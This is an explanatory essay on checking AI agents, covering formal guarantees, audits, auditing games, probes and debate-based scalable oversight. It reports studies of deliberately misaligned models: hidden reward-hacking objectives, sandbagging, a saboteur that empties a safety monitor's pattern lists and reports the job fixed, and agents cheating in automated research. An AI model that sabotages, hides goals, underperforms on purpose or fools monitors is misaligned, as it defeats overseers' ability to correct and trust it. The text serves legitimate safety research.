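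Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answers critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She stresses that the guarantees are always relative to a model, but that this model need not describe the world completely. A cautious model can leave out detail if it treats whatever it cannot predict as potentially dangerous. For example, a laboratory that makes DNA to order could accept only sequences on an approved list, without simulating what every other sequence does to a human body.

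Ammann's reply works where refusing unfamiliar requests is acceptable. The DNA laboratory would turn away a lot of legitimate research, and its approved list could still contain a mistake. Refusals would be a bigger problem for a general assistant, because nearly every conversation includes something that a cautious model would not cover. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against guarantees for open-ended systems and much weaker against a guarantee that a program cannot read a particular database.

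Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million to pursue this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. By late 2026, progress on the framework was uneven. AI systems had become much better at finding formal proofs, as OpenAI's manuscripts showed, which makes it more realistic to require a proof with each change an agent submits. Verifying the agent's own network was still far off, since the crosscoder researchers could not obtain a meaningful guarantee for a model with 33 million parameters.

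Better methods of finding proofs help much less with writing the specification. The company might soon be able to demand a proof that no change exposes a customer's record, but someone would first have to define "exposes". A definition based on file permissions would be easy to check, but it would miss an agent that reads the record legitimately and then mentions its contents in a reply to the wrong customer.

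## What can an audit find that a test cannot?

An auditor can find problems that nobody thought to specify. Suppose an agent repairs a payment fault by writing code that recognises the inputs in the test file and returns the expected answers. The code passes the tests, and a proof could correctly show that the agent never changed the test file. An auditor reading the logs might notice that the agent copied the answers from that file. If she also had the developer's training records, she might discover that the developer rewarded the agent for passing tests without checking how it passed them. That would give her a reason to look for the same trick in the agent's other changes.

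### What an auditor can examine

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Besides black-box and white-box access, it describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor with only black-box access has to find prompts that make a model misbehave by trial and error. If she has the parameters, she can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would push the model towards a bad output, and use it to choose her next attempt. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Still, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an openly available model and then trying them on the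 closed ones.

White-box access also lets an auditor train a copy of the model further. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying knowledge, and retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that teaching. A test of the original model would record only refusals, while the retrained copy shows what someone who stole the model could do with it.

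A model's internal activity can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. Without access to that activity, an auditor can only compare the model's answers to liberal and conservative users. If she could not tell from the internal activity which kind of user the model was answering, she would have better evidence that it does not tailor its answers. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the activity might encode the difference in a way her method misses.

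An audit of the training data can reveal where a fault came from. Researchers who searched widely used collections of images and text found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Testers would not have been able to trace a model's behaviour back to those files by prompting it, however many prompts they tried.

Documents may describe a system that differs from the one in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it yields evidence about the system itself. A model that can recognise an audit could behave differently during it, so the paper goes too far in adding that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

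An auditor may need only black-box access if the system is small enough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. Astra could only query the models for predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Also giving Astra the parameters of two unaltered networks made its descriptions of them barely more accurate. These models have only 25 inputs and cannot detect an audit, so the result may not carry over to language models.

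Astra also raised many doubtful alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. A short script found all 24 planted flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds to look for, which an auditor of a language model seldom knows.

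### Hunting for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how well an audit works only if they already know what is wrong with the model. In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group investigates without knowing what the fault is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind with human teams. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing the task as its designers intended, and the researchers had trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it.

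Marks's team introduced the technique of making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and later auditors have borrowed it. Developers train a model to keep a secret when it answers as the assistant, and that training may not carry over when the model writes as someone else.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on an automated auditor, a language-model agent that could replay the same game many times. The agent could talk to the target model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong theory. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

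Searching the training data and interpreting the model's internal activity were both key to winning, and a tester with black-box access could have done neither. But the researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so its 42% success rate may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar model. A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

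### Fifty-six models with something to hide

We can learn little about audits in general from a single model with a hidden objective, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four versions. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another closely resembled what the agent with the payment fault did. When given an impossible programming problem, the model wrote code that returned the answers in the test cases and presented it as a complete solution.

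The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers then gave the agent different tools in addition to ordinary conversation.

| Extra tool | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
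| Making it write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of its answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to a model's internals, but they need more control over the conversation than a customer normally has. Two tools made the agent perform worse. The summaries distracted it from its own leads, and the alteration meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they did not have.

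Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and then trained not to admit to it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models trained on example conversations and also penalised for confessing. On this second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model cannot know which group the model resembles.

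All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one. This gap is serious because the agent makes ten guesses, and a manager who received ten theories about her coding agents would still have to work out whether any was true.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to turn a model's internal activity into evidence. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. An auditor collects answers she knows to be honest and others she knows to be deceptive, and records one list for each answer. She then looks for a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two groups.

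Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the honest answers produce (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the deceptive ones produce (4, 1) and (5, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first gives −2 for both honest answers and 3 for both deceptive ones. She sets the alarm halfway between these scores, at 0.5. A new answer that produces (4, 2) scores 2, so the probe flags it.

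The probe has picked up a difference between the two groups of examples, but that difference might not be deception. If the deceptive examples happened to contain more double negatives, the probe might be responding to grammar.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute to detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's true ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Investigators then had 160 person-hours to question the models and probe their internal activity. They identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

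The investigators then had another 80 person-hours, and this time they could also train the models. Training on one correct example of a test task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The team still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer who only wants to measure a model's capabilities could still use this method, because it removes the underperformance even if no one can tell which models were sandbagging.

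The harm from false alarms depends on how people use the flags. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive changes and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 20 of the company's 200,000 daily changes are deceptive, the probe will flag about 2,018 changes, 18 of them deceptive. Reviewing the flagged changes would take about 500 hours, compared with 50,000 for all of them, so the probe would be very useful for choosing what to read. But a flag would be a poor basis for declaring an agent dishonest, since more than 99% of the flagged changes would be honest.

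Sparse autoencoders produce evidence that is easier to interpret. They work like crosscoders, but each one covers a single layer and describes that layer's activity with a few features from a large collection. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. One of the behaviours planted in AuditBench's models was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in only one of 16 investigations when it relied on conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked the model about particular policies, and succeeded in eight of 16. Two of the tools that work without internal access did better, with 15 of 16.

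The same tool failed on the model that copied answers from test cases. The tool gave a good clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a theory against evidence is much easier than thinking of the right theory.

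Such explanations also cover only part of a network. The AuditBench tool examined one layer while the model answered 50 general prompts. It kept the 50 strongest features at each position in the text and discarded positions where those features shared no theme. If the activity behind a hidden behaviour occurred in another layer, or only in response to an unusual request, the auditor would not have seen it.

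### When a model explains itself

Auditors can read a model's written reasoning much more easily than its internal activity. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark of specially trained models, suggests that white-box methods add little when a model's explanations are honest. When a model explained its decisions faithfully, asking it questions predicted its behaviour at least as well as any of the white-box methods. When the explanations were missing or misleading, some of those methods predicted its behaviour better than questioning did.

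A model's written reasoning can reveal an aim that its actions conceal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained several models to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one simulated conversation, an employee pressed a model to release another AI system without authorisation. The model refused and correctly said that the rule he cited did not exist. A test that recorded only this action would have passed the model. But in its reasoning, the model had written that its "actual hidden goal" was sabotage, and that refusing might win it enough trust to do more damage later.

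Auditors cannot count on such confessions. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the confessions may be a by-product of how they trained their models. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced those decisions. For example, an agent might choose a software library because the manager seemed to like it, then justify the choice by citing speed and security. A model may also misbehave without any written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues note that they could not have caught their sandbagging models by reading their reasoning, because training had instilled the habit directly.

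OpenAI has reported that written reasoning was less useful for monitoring GPT-6 Astra than for monitoring its earlier models. If that continues, auditors will lose some of the evidence that is easiest to collect. Even now, innocent reasoning gives them little reassurance, though a written plan to sabotage the company is a strong reason to investigate.

### Rehearsing a real audit

Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs to find out whether Anthropic's audits would catch one. Those audits rely on Petri, a tool that Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A person writes short descriptions of situations to explore. An auditor model then plays out each situation with the target model, inventing users, software tools and the tools' results. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts for worrying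 behaviour.

The researchers prepared three sabotaging models and two harmless ones, then ran Petri on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting descriptions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each harmless one.

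In one transcript, a user asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of suspicious patterns that the monitor searched for, then reported that it had fixed the service. The monitor would presumably have stopped crashing, so it would have passed a test of whether it was running.

The automated audit alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Petri had almost always scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its overall report left them out, and its averages obscured them because they covered thousands of conversations in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly.

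The sabotaging models were easy to catch in one respect, because nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if its sabotage always looks like an honest mistake.

### What a clean audit is worth

Five models are too few to establish how reliable an audit is. Catching all three saboteurs gives 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 37%, and clearing both harmless models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

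Suppose, though, that the company knew its audit would find 42% of hidden objectives and never raise a false alarm. A misaligned agent would then have a 58% chance of passing the audit. If the evaluator began with odds of 9 to 1 that an agent was aligned, a clean audit would raise them to about 15.5 to 1 (9 divided by 0.58), or from 90% confidence to 94%. That gain is useful for a high-risk decision, but it still leaves a 6% chance that the agent is misaligned. She cannot do this calculation for a real agent, because nobody has measured how often audits miss misalignment that arises by itself.

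Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a natural fault could be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help with natural ones. But planted faults could also be harder to find. Taylor's team built its models to defeat the investigators, and a fault that arose by accident might be much less well hidden.

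Audit results are also uncertain because a model may behave differently if it notices that the setting is artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, developed a score for how well Petri's transcripts pass for real work. Giving the auditor model real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits. Even so, Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

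### How financial auditors manage

Accountants have long audited organisations whose records nobody could read in full. They examine a sample of transactions and estimate how much error the rest contain. An AI auditor can do the same with an agent's logs, and the rule of three then applies to whatever faults she can recognise. Petri's conversations are not a sample of the agent's ordinary work, because the auditor model invents them to provoke bad behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare models and attach no meaning to their absolute size. Nobody can use such a score to estimate how many bad changes an agent will make in a given month.

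Financial auditors also rely on internal controls, the routines a business uses to prevent and expose mistakes. For example, one employee might order goods while another approves the payment. If an auditor checks that this routine works, she can examine fewer invoices. The software company could similarly keep logs that the agents cannot edit and prevent any agent from approving its own changes. The auditor could test these controls by planting faults, as researchers do in auditing games. But two employees would have to conspire to approve a false invoice, whereas two copies of one model might pass the same bad change because they share a flaw.

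Accountants have personal reasons to be careful too, since they can be sued or lose the right to practise if they approve false accounts. Casper and colleagues describe how American law supports careful auditing with common professional standards and rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. When they wrote in January 2024, AI auditing had no widely adopted norms, and developers mostly evaluated their own systems. In the saboteur experiment, an Anthropic researcher also audited Anthropic's own models, although he did not know which ones were harmless.

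Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, while the company has no equally exact rules for fairness to customers. Even with those rules, a clean financial audit offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001.

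## Can machines do the checking for people?

People cannot review 200,000 changes a day, so the company could have machines review them. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus thinks it has no other choice. He argues that review works only when author and reviewer work at similar speeds, and that a slow reviewer paired with a fast author will eventually approve everything unread. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", which means that AI should check the code AI writes.

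The company would then need a reason to trust the reviewing agents. If its only reason is that other agents approved them, it needs a reason to trust those agents too. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, usually helped by AI, supervise work they could not judge unaided. Many of these methods rely on the fact that checking work can be easier than producing it. They arrange the machines' work so that a person has to check only a small piece personally.

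### Two machines and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two champions play the game to the end, she can count the score.

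Suppose a system called Alice examines 1,048,576 changes, a little over five days of the company's output, and reports that exactly 12 of them break the company's written policy. A rival system, Bob, disputes the count. Reading every change would take people 262,144 hours. Instead, a human judge tells Alice to divide the changes into two halves and give a count for each, say 7 and 5. These add up to 12, so if 12 is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts is wrong too. Bob picks the count it disputes, and Alice divides that half the same way. After 20 divisions, only one change remains in dispute, and the judge reads it in 15 minutes.

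At each division, Bob says whether the mistake is in the first half. Twenty such yes-or-no answers form a tree with 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves, each of which is a different change. The judge follows only one path of 20 steps through the tree. Bob chose that path to expose Alice, but if all of her counts are right, every path he could choose ends at a change she described correctly, and he loses.

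The same method works for other long calculations, and Irving and colleagues use it to count prime numbers. Ordinary arguments also form trees. In another of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They leave out other points, such as the beaches or the weather, because each picks the single reply most likely to win.

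Bob has to be very capable for this to work. To choose the right half every time, he has to know how the judge would rule on each of the million changes. If he and Alice misread the policy in the same way, he will not dispute her count.

### What the theorems promise

A judge who works in polynomial time can settle only fairly easy questions by herself. If one machine gives her certificates, she can also confirm the "yes" answers to questions in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that with two opposed debaters she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players played perfectly.

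The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning each debater always finds the best possible argument, however much computation that requires. No real system can do this, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge would have to read. Suppose the dispute is about a calculation with 2^40 elementary steps, about a trillion. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 40 bits to find out which step he means, then three more for Alice's result and the two values that went into it. In general, for a calculation with s steps, she needs to read at most

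log₂(s) + 3 bits.

Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at 10 bits per second, so at that rate 43 bits would take a person about four seconds. The volume of a machine's work therefore does not, in principle, prevent people from checking it, provided that the question can be written as a calculation and Bob can always find the mistake.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Mathematicians knew in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 was not prime, 27 years before Cole presented its factors. Bob runs such a test and knows that Alice is wrong. She then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to challenge a particular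 range, but he can only guess which one contains a factor, so he will probably lose.

One side in a debate can break an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and researchers encountered it in experiments in 2020 as well as in theory.

One response is to make the debater write out everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must produce a complete argument that a person could judge at any point. For a change to the company's software, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance.

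*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction right, and the reward is proportional to his error.

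Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten parts is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that part into ten and hides the flaw in the same way, he will be off by about one point. She therefore gains almost nothing by making the flaw hard to find.

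Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's winnings without using vastly more computation than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that at least a quarter are wrong is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4.

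An honest Alice can therefore lose with a correct argument that depends delicately on every part. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the argument gets deeper, because her guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth. To keep a dishonest Alice's winnings below that, the proof may require Bob to do computation that grows with the square of four million. An earlier version of the work had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

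### How judges do in experiments

The theorems assume a judge who rules correctly once the dispute is small enough, but experiments with real judges have given mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues gave judges and debaters the same information and found little or no benefit. Part of the gain in the first study may have come from debaters quoting useful passages to the judge.

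Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, worked out when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each was right. In one condition, called consultancy, the strong model defended its answer. In the other, a critic could also agree or disagree with the answer. Because programs could check the solutions, the researchers knew which verdicts were correct.

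The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In one pair, the score rose by 14 points even though the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles and the stronger model could solve 62.5%. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange with rebuttals, so one good objection might give the company most of the benefit. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and every task had an answer that a program could check.

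Debate may help people more than it helps weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

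| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting, weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the gains in the table are unlikely to be. Even so, people who had read a debate were right 57.6% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Those who were at least 85% sure after a debate were more reliable, and were right three times out of four, but they made up only about 28% of the sample.

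Debaters can also persuade people by means other than evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's view. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick. Speaking order had an even larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

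Liu and colleagues told the models to use the tricks and kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. It could also be larger, because training rewards any tactic that wins. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary training on an AI system's feedback.

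The two sides can also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step before a judge ruled. In the pair where the judge's ability made a difference, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did about 3% worse with stronger ones. The best format may therefore depend on how much less capable the judge is than the systems being judged.

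### Machines that do alignment research

Machines can also look for ways to make other models safer, which raises the question of who checks what they find. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on a single chip and building on one another's results.

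A separate program scored every trained model on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on some tests and ignoring another. It also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the original model on a further test the agents had never seen.

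For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

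People could check the outcome in one important sense, because they had chosen the tests beforehand and an agent could not improve its score by arguing. They could not rerun every method to inspect it, so each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules.

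The researchers excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, or about 38, for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test or hid their use of forbidden data. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that monitoring caught, and the copy of Claude that approved the methods could have missed the same problems the agents missed.

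The tests also measure only part of what people care about, so a model can do well on several tests of deception and still deceive people in ways that none of them covers. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because good tests for them already existed. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous where people are bad at judging the work, because errors then go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues list research on scalable oversight itself as one of the tasks that are hard to supervise.

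### Who supervises the supervisor?

Yampolskiy's question of who checks the checker applies to all these methods. Gumbau Mezquita formalizes it using a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below, and proves that no such tower, however tall, can unconditionally guarantee that the system at the bottom will stay safe. This is because no algorithm can determine in advance, for every possible supervisor, whether it will still do its job after modifying itself, and any supervisor added on top has the same problem.

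He concludes that scalable oversight faces a dilemma. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches has blind spots that the system could exploit, but a supervisor strong enough to have no blind spots is itself an advanced AI that nobody can verify.

The theorem assumes that every supervisor in the tower modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be able to run any program, but he does not show that it must also modify itself. The company could keep its reviewing model fixed, or use a proof checker short enough for people to read. As with Rice's theorem, the lack of a method that works for every supervisor does not rule out good evidence about a particular one.

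His argument about weak supervisors also applies poorly to debate. He proves that a supervisor who looks only at a set of situations chosen in advance will miss some violation outside that set. A debate judge looks at very little, but Bob searches everything before choosing what she sees. In the earlier example, she read one change in a million, and Alice could not know beforehand which one it would be.

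This answer makes the judge dependent on Bob. If he overlooks a violation or chooses not to mention it, she will never see it. Relying on debate therefore requires evidence that the opponents are capable and really oppose each other. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what people would have to show before trusting an AI research agent trained through debate. They would have to show that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The experiments with judges mainly test the link between winning and honesty, and they do not yet show that this link is strong.

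### Copies make the same mistakes

Using several copies of a model as reviewers only partly makes up for its weaknesses, because the copies share its flaws. If a model misses 10 out of every 100 bad changes, and 8 of those contain faults it never recognises, a hundred copies of it would still miss those 8.

Discussion between copies of a model can make their judgments less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and let them talk after reading a debate. When the copies had to agree, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they didn't have to agree, the only copy on a panel with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only copy with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time.

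Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result supports having a different developer's model review the agents' code, and collecting the reviewers' verdicts before they can influence one another. But models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, so the company should measure how often they miss the same faults.

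### Building trust in steps

A weaker model can be a useful checker if people have better reasons to trust it than the stronger model it checks. For example, a company may have used an older model for years and know how it tends to behave. Elasky and colleagues showed that a weaker model can sometimes judge a stronger one with the help of a good critic. They suggest that the company first test this arrangement on problems with known answers, measuring whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

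The company could then extend this trust one step at a time, using a model it trusts to check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) analyses this process, called nested scalable oversight. Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but the company would need more of them, and each one could fail. If each of ten steps independently had a 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

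Engels used four games to measure how a supervisor's success depends on the difference in ability between it and the system it supervises. Ability was expressed as an Elo score, the rating used in chess, where a player rated 400 higher is expected to take about 91% of the points. Across a gap of 400 in general ability, the estimated success rate of nested oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding a flaw planted in code, and 9.4% for a war game. These rates fell further as the supervised systems got stronger.

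The figures come from particular games and a simplified model, so they don't predict how well the company's reviewers would perform. They do suggest that the company should take small steps and test each one thoroughly. Debate did about five times as well as finding a flaw in code, which is the game closest to the company's problem.

People can test machine reviewers only on cases where they already know the answer. Even if the reviewers caught every fault a company planted, the company would have to assume that they do equally well on faults that people could not recognise and so could not have planted. That assumption is weakest for the most advanced work, where the company needs the reviewers most.

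### What is left for people to judge

Monperrus is right that the company cannot have a person approve every change. The software company that He and colleagues studied was already moving in the direction Monperrus describes. His rule makes most sense for questions whose answers do not depend on opinion, such as whether a program crashes or a proof follows from its assumptions.

Leaving the checking to machines makes less sense for alignment, because people's judgements help define what the machines are supposed to match. For this reason, Irving and colleagues make a person the final judge of every debate between AI systems, although they would train a model to predict her verdict in most debates. Voudouris and colleagues list the weaknesses of human judgement but want to strengthen it rather than remove it. Carro and colleagues take the poor results of their AI judges as a warning against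 fully automated training and monitoring.

Debate is a partial compromise between these views, because machines do nearly all the reading and a person decides the one point they cannot settle. It works best when she can decide that point confidently. Two debaters could show her that the fourth screen of a cancellation page hides the button and that half of all customers give up there, but she would still have to decide whether that is unfair. If the machine reviewers concluded that it was fair and the people who wrote the policy disagreed, the company would have no further test that could show the machines were right.

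## Does a verified system stay verified?

Suppose one copy of the company's agent has passed every test, proof and audit the company could arrange. The company runs 4,000 copies, which read one another's code and messages. It will replace the underlying model within months, and by then its customers and suppliers will have changed too. Each of these differences could make the original conclusion that the agent is aligned wrong.

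### From one agent to four thousand

Some properties hold for a whole group of agents if they hold for each agent. If no agent ever alters a test file, no group of agents does either, because a group can alter a file only through one of its members. But a group can break a rule that no customer's record may reach an outsider even when each agent does something acceptable. For example, one agent might copy a record into a shared log to help diagnose a fault, as its ticket allows, and another might then send the shared logs, including that record, to a supplier, as its own ticket requires.

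Even the rule about test files carries over only if the check on one agent covered everything it might receive, including messages from other agents. An evaluator who has tested the agent only on tickets from people knows little about what it does when 50 copies of it urge it to make an exception.

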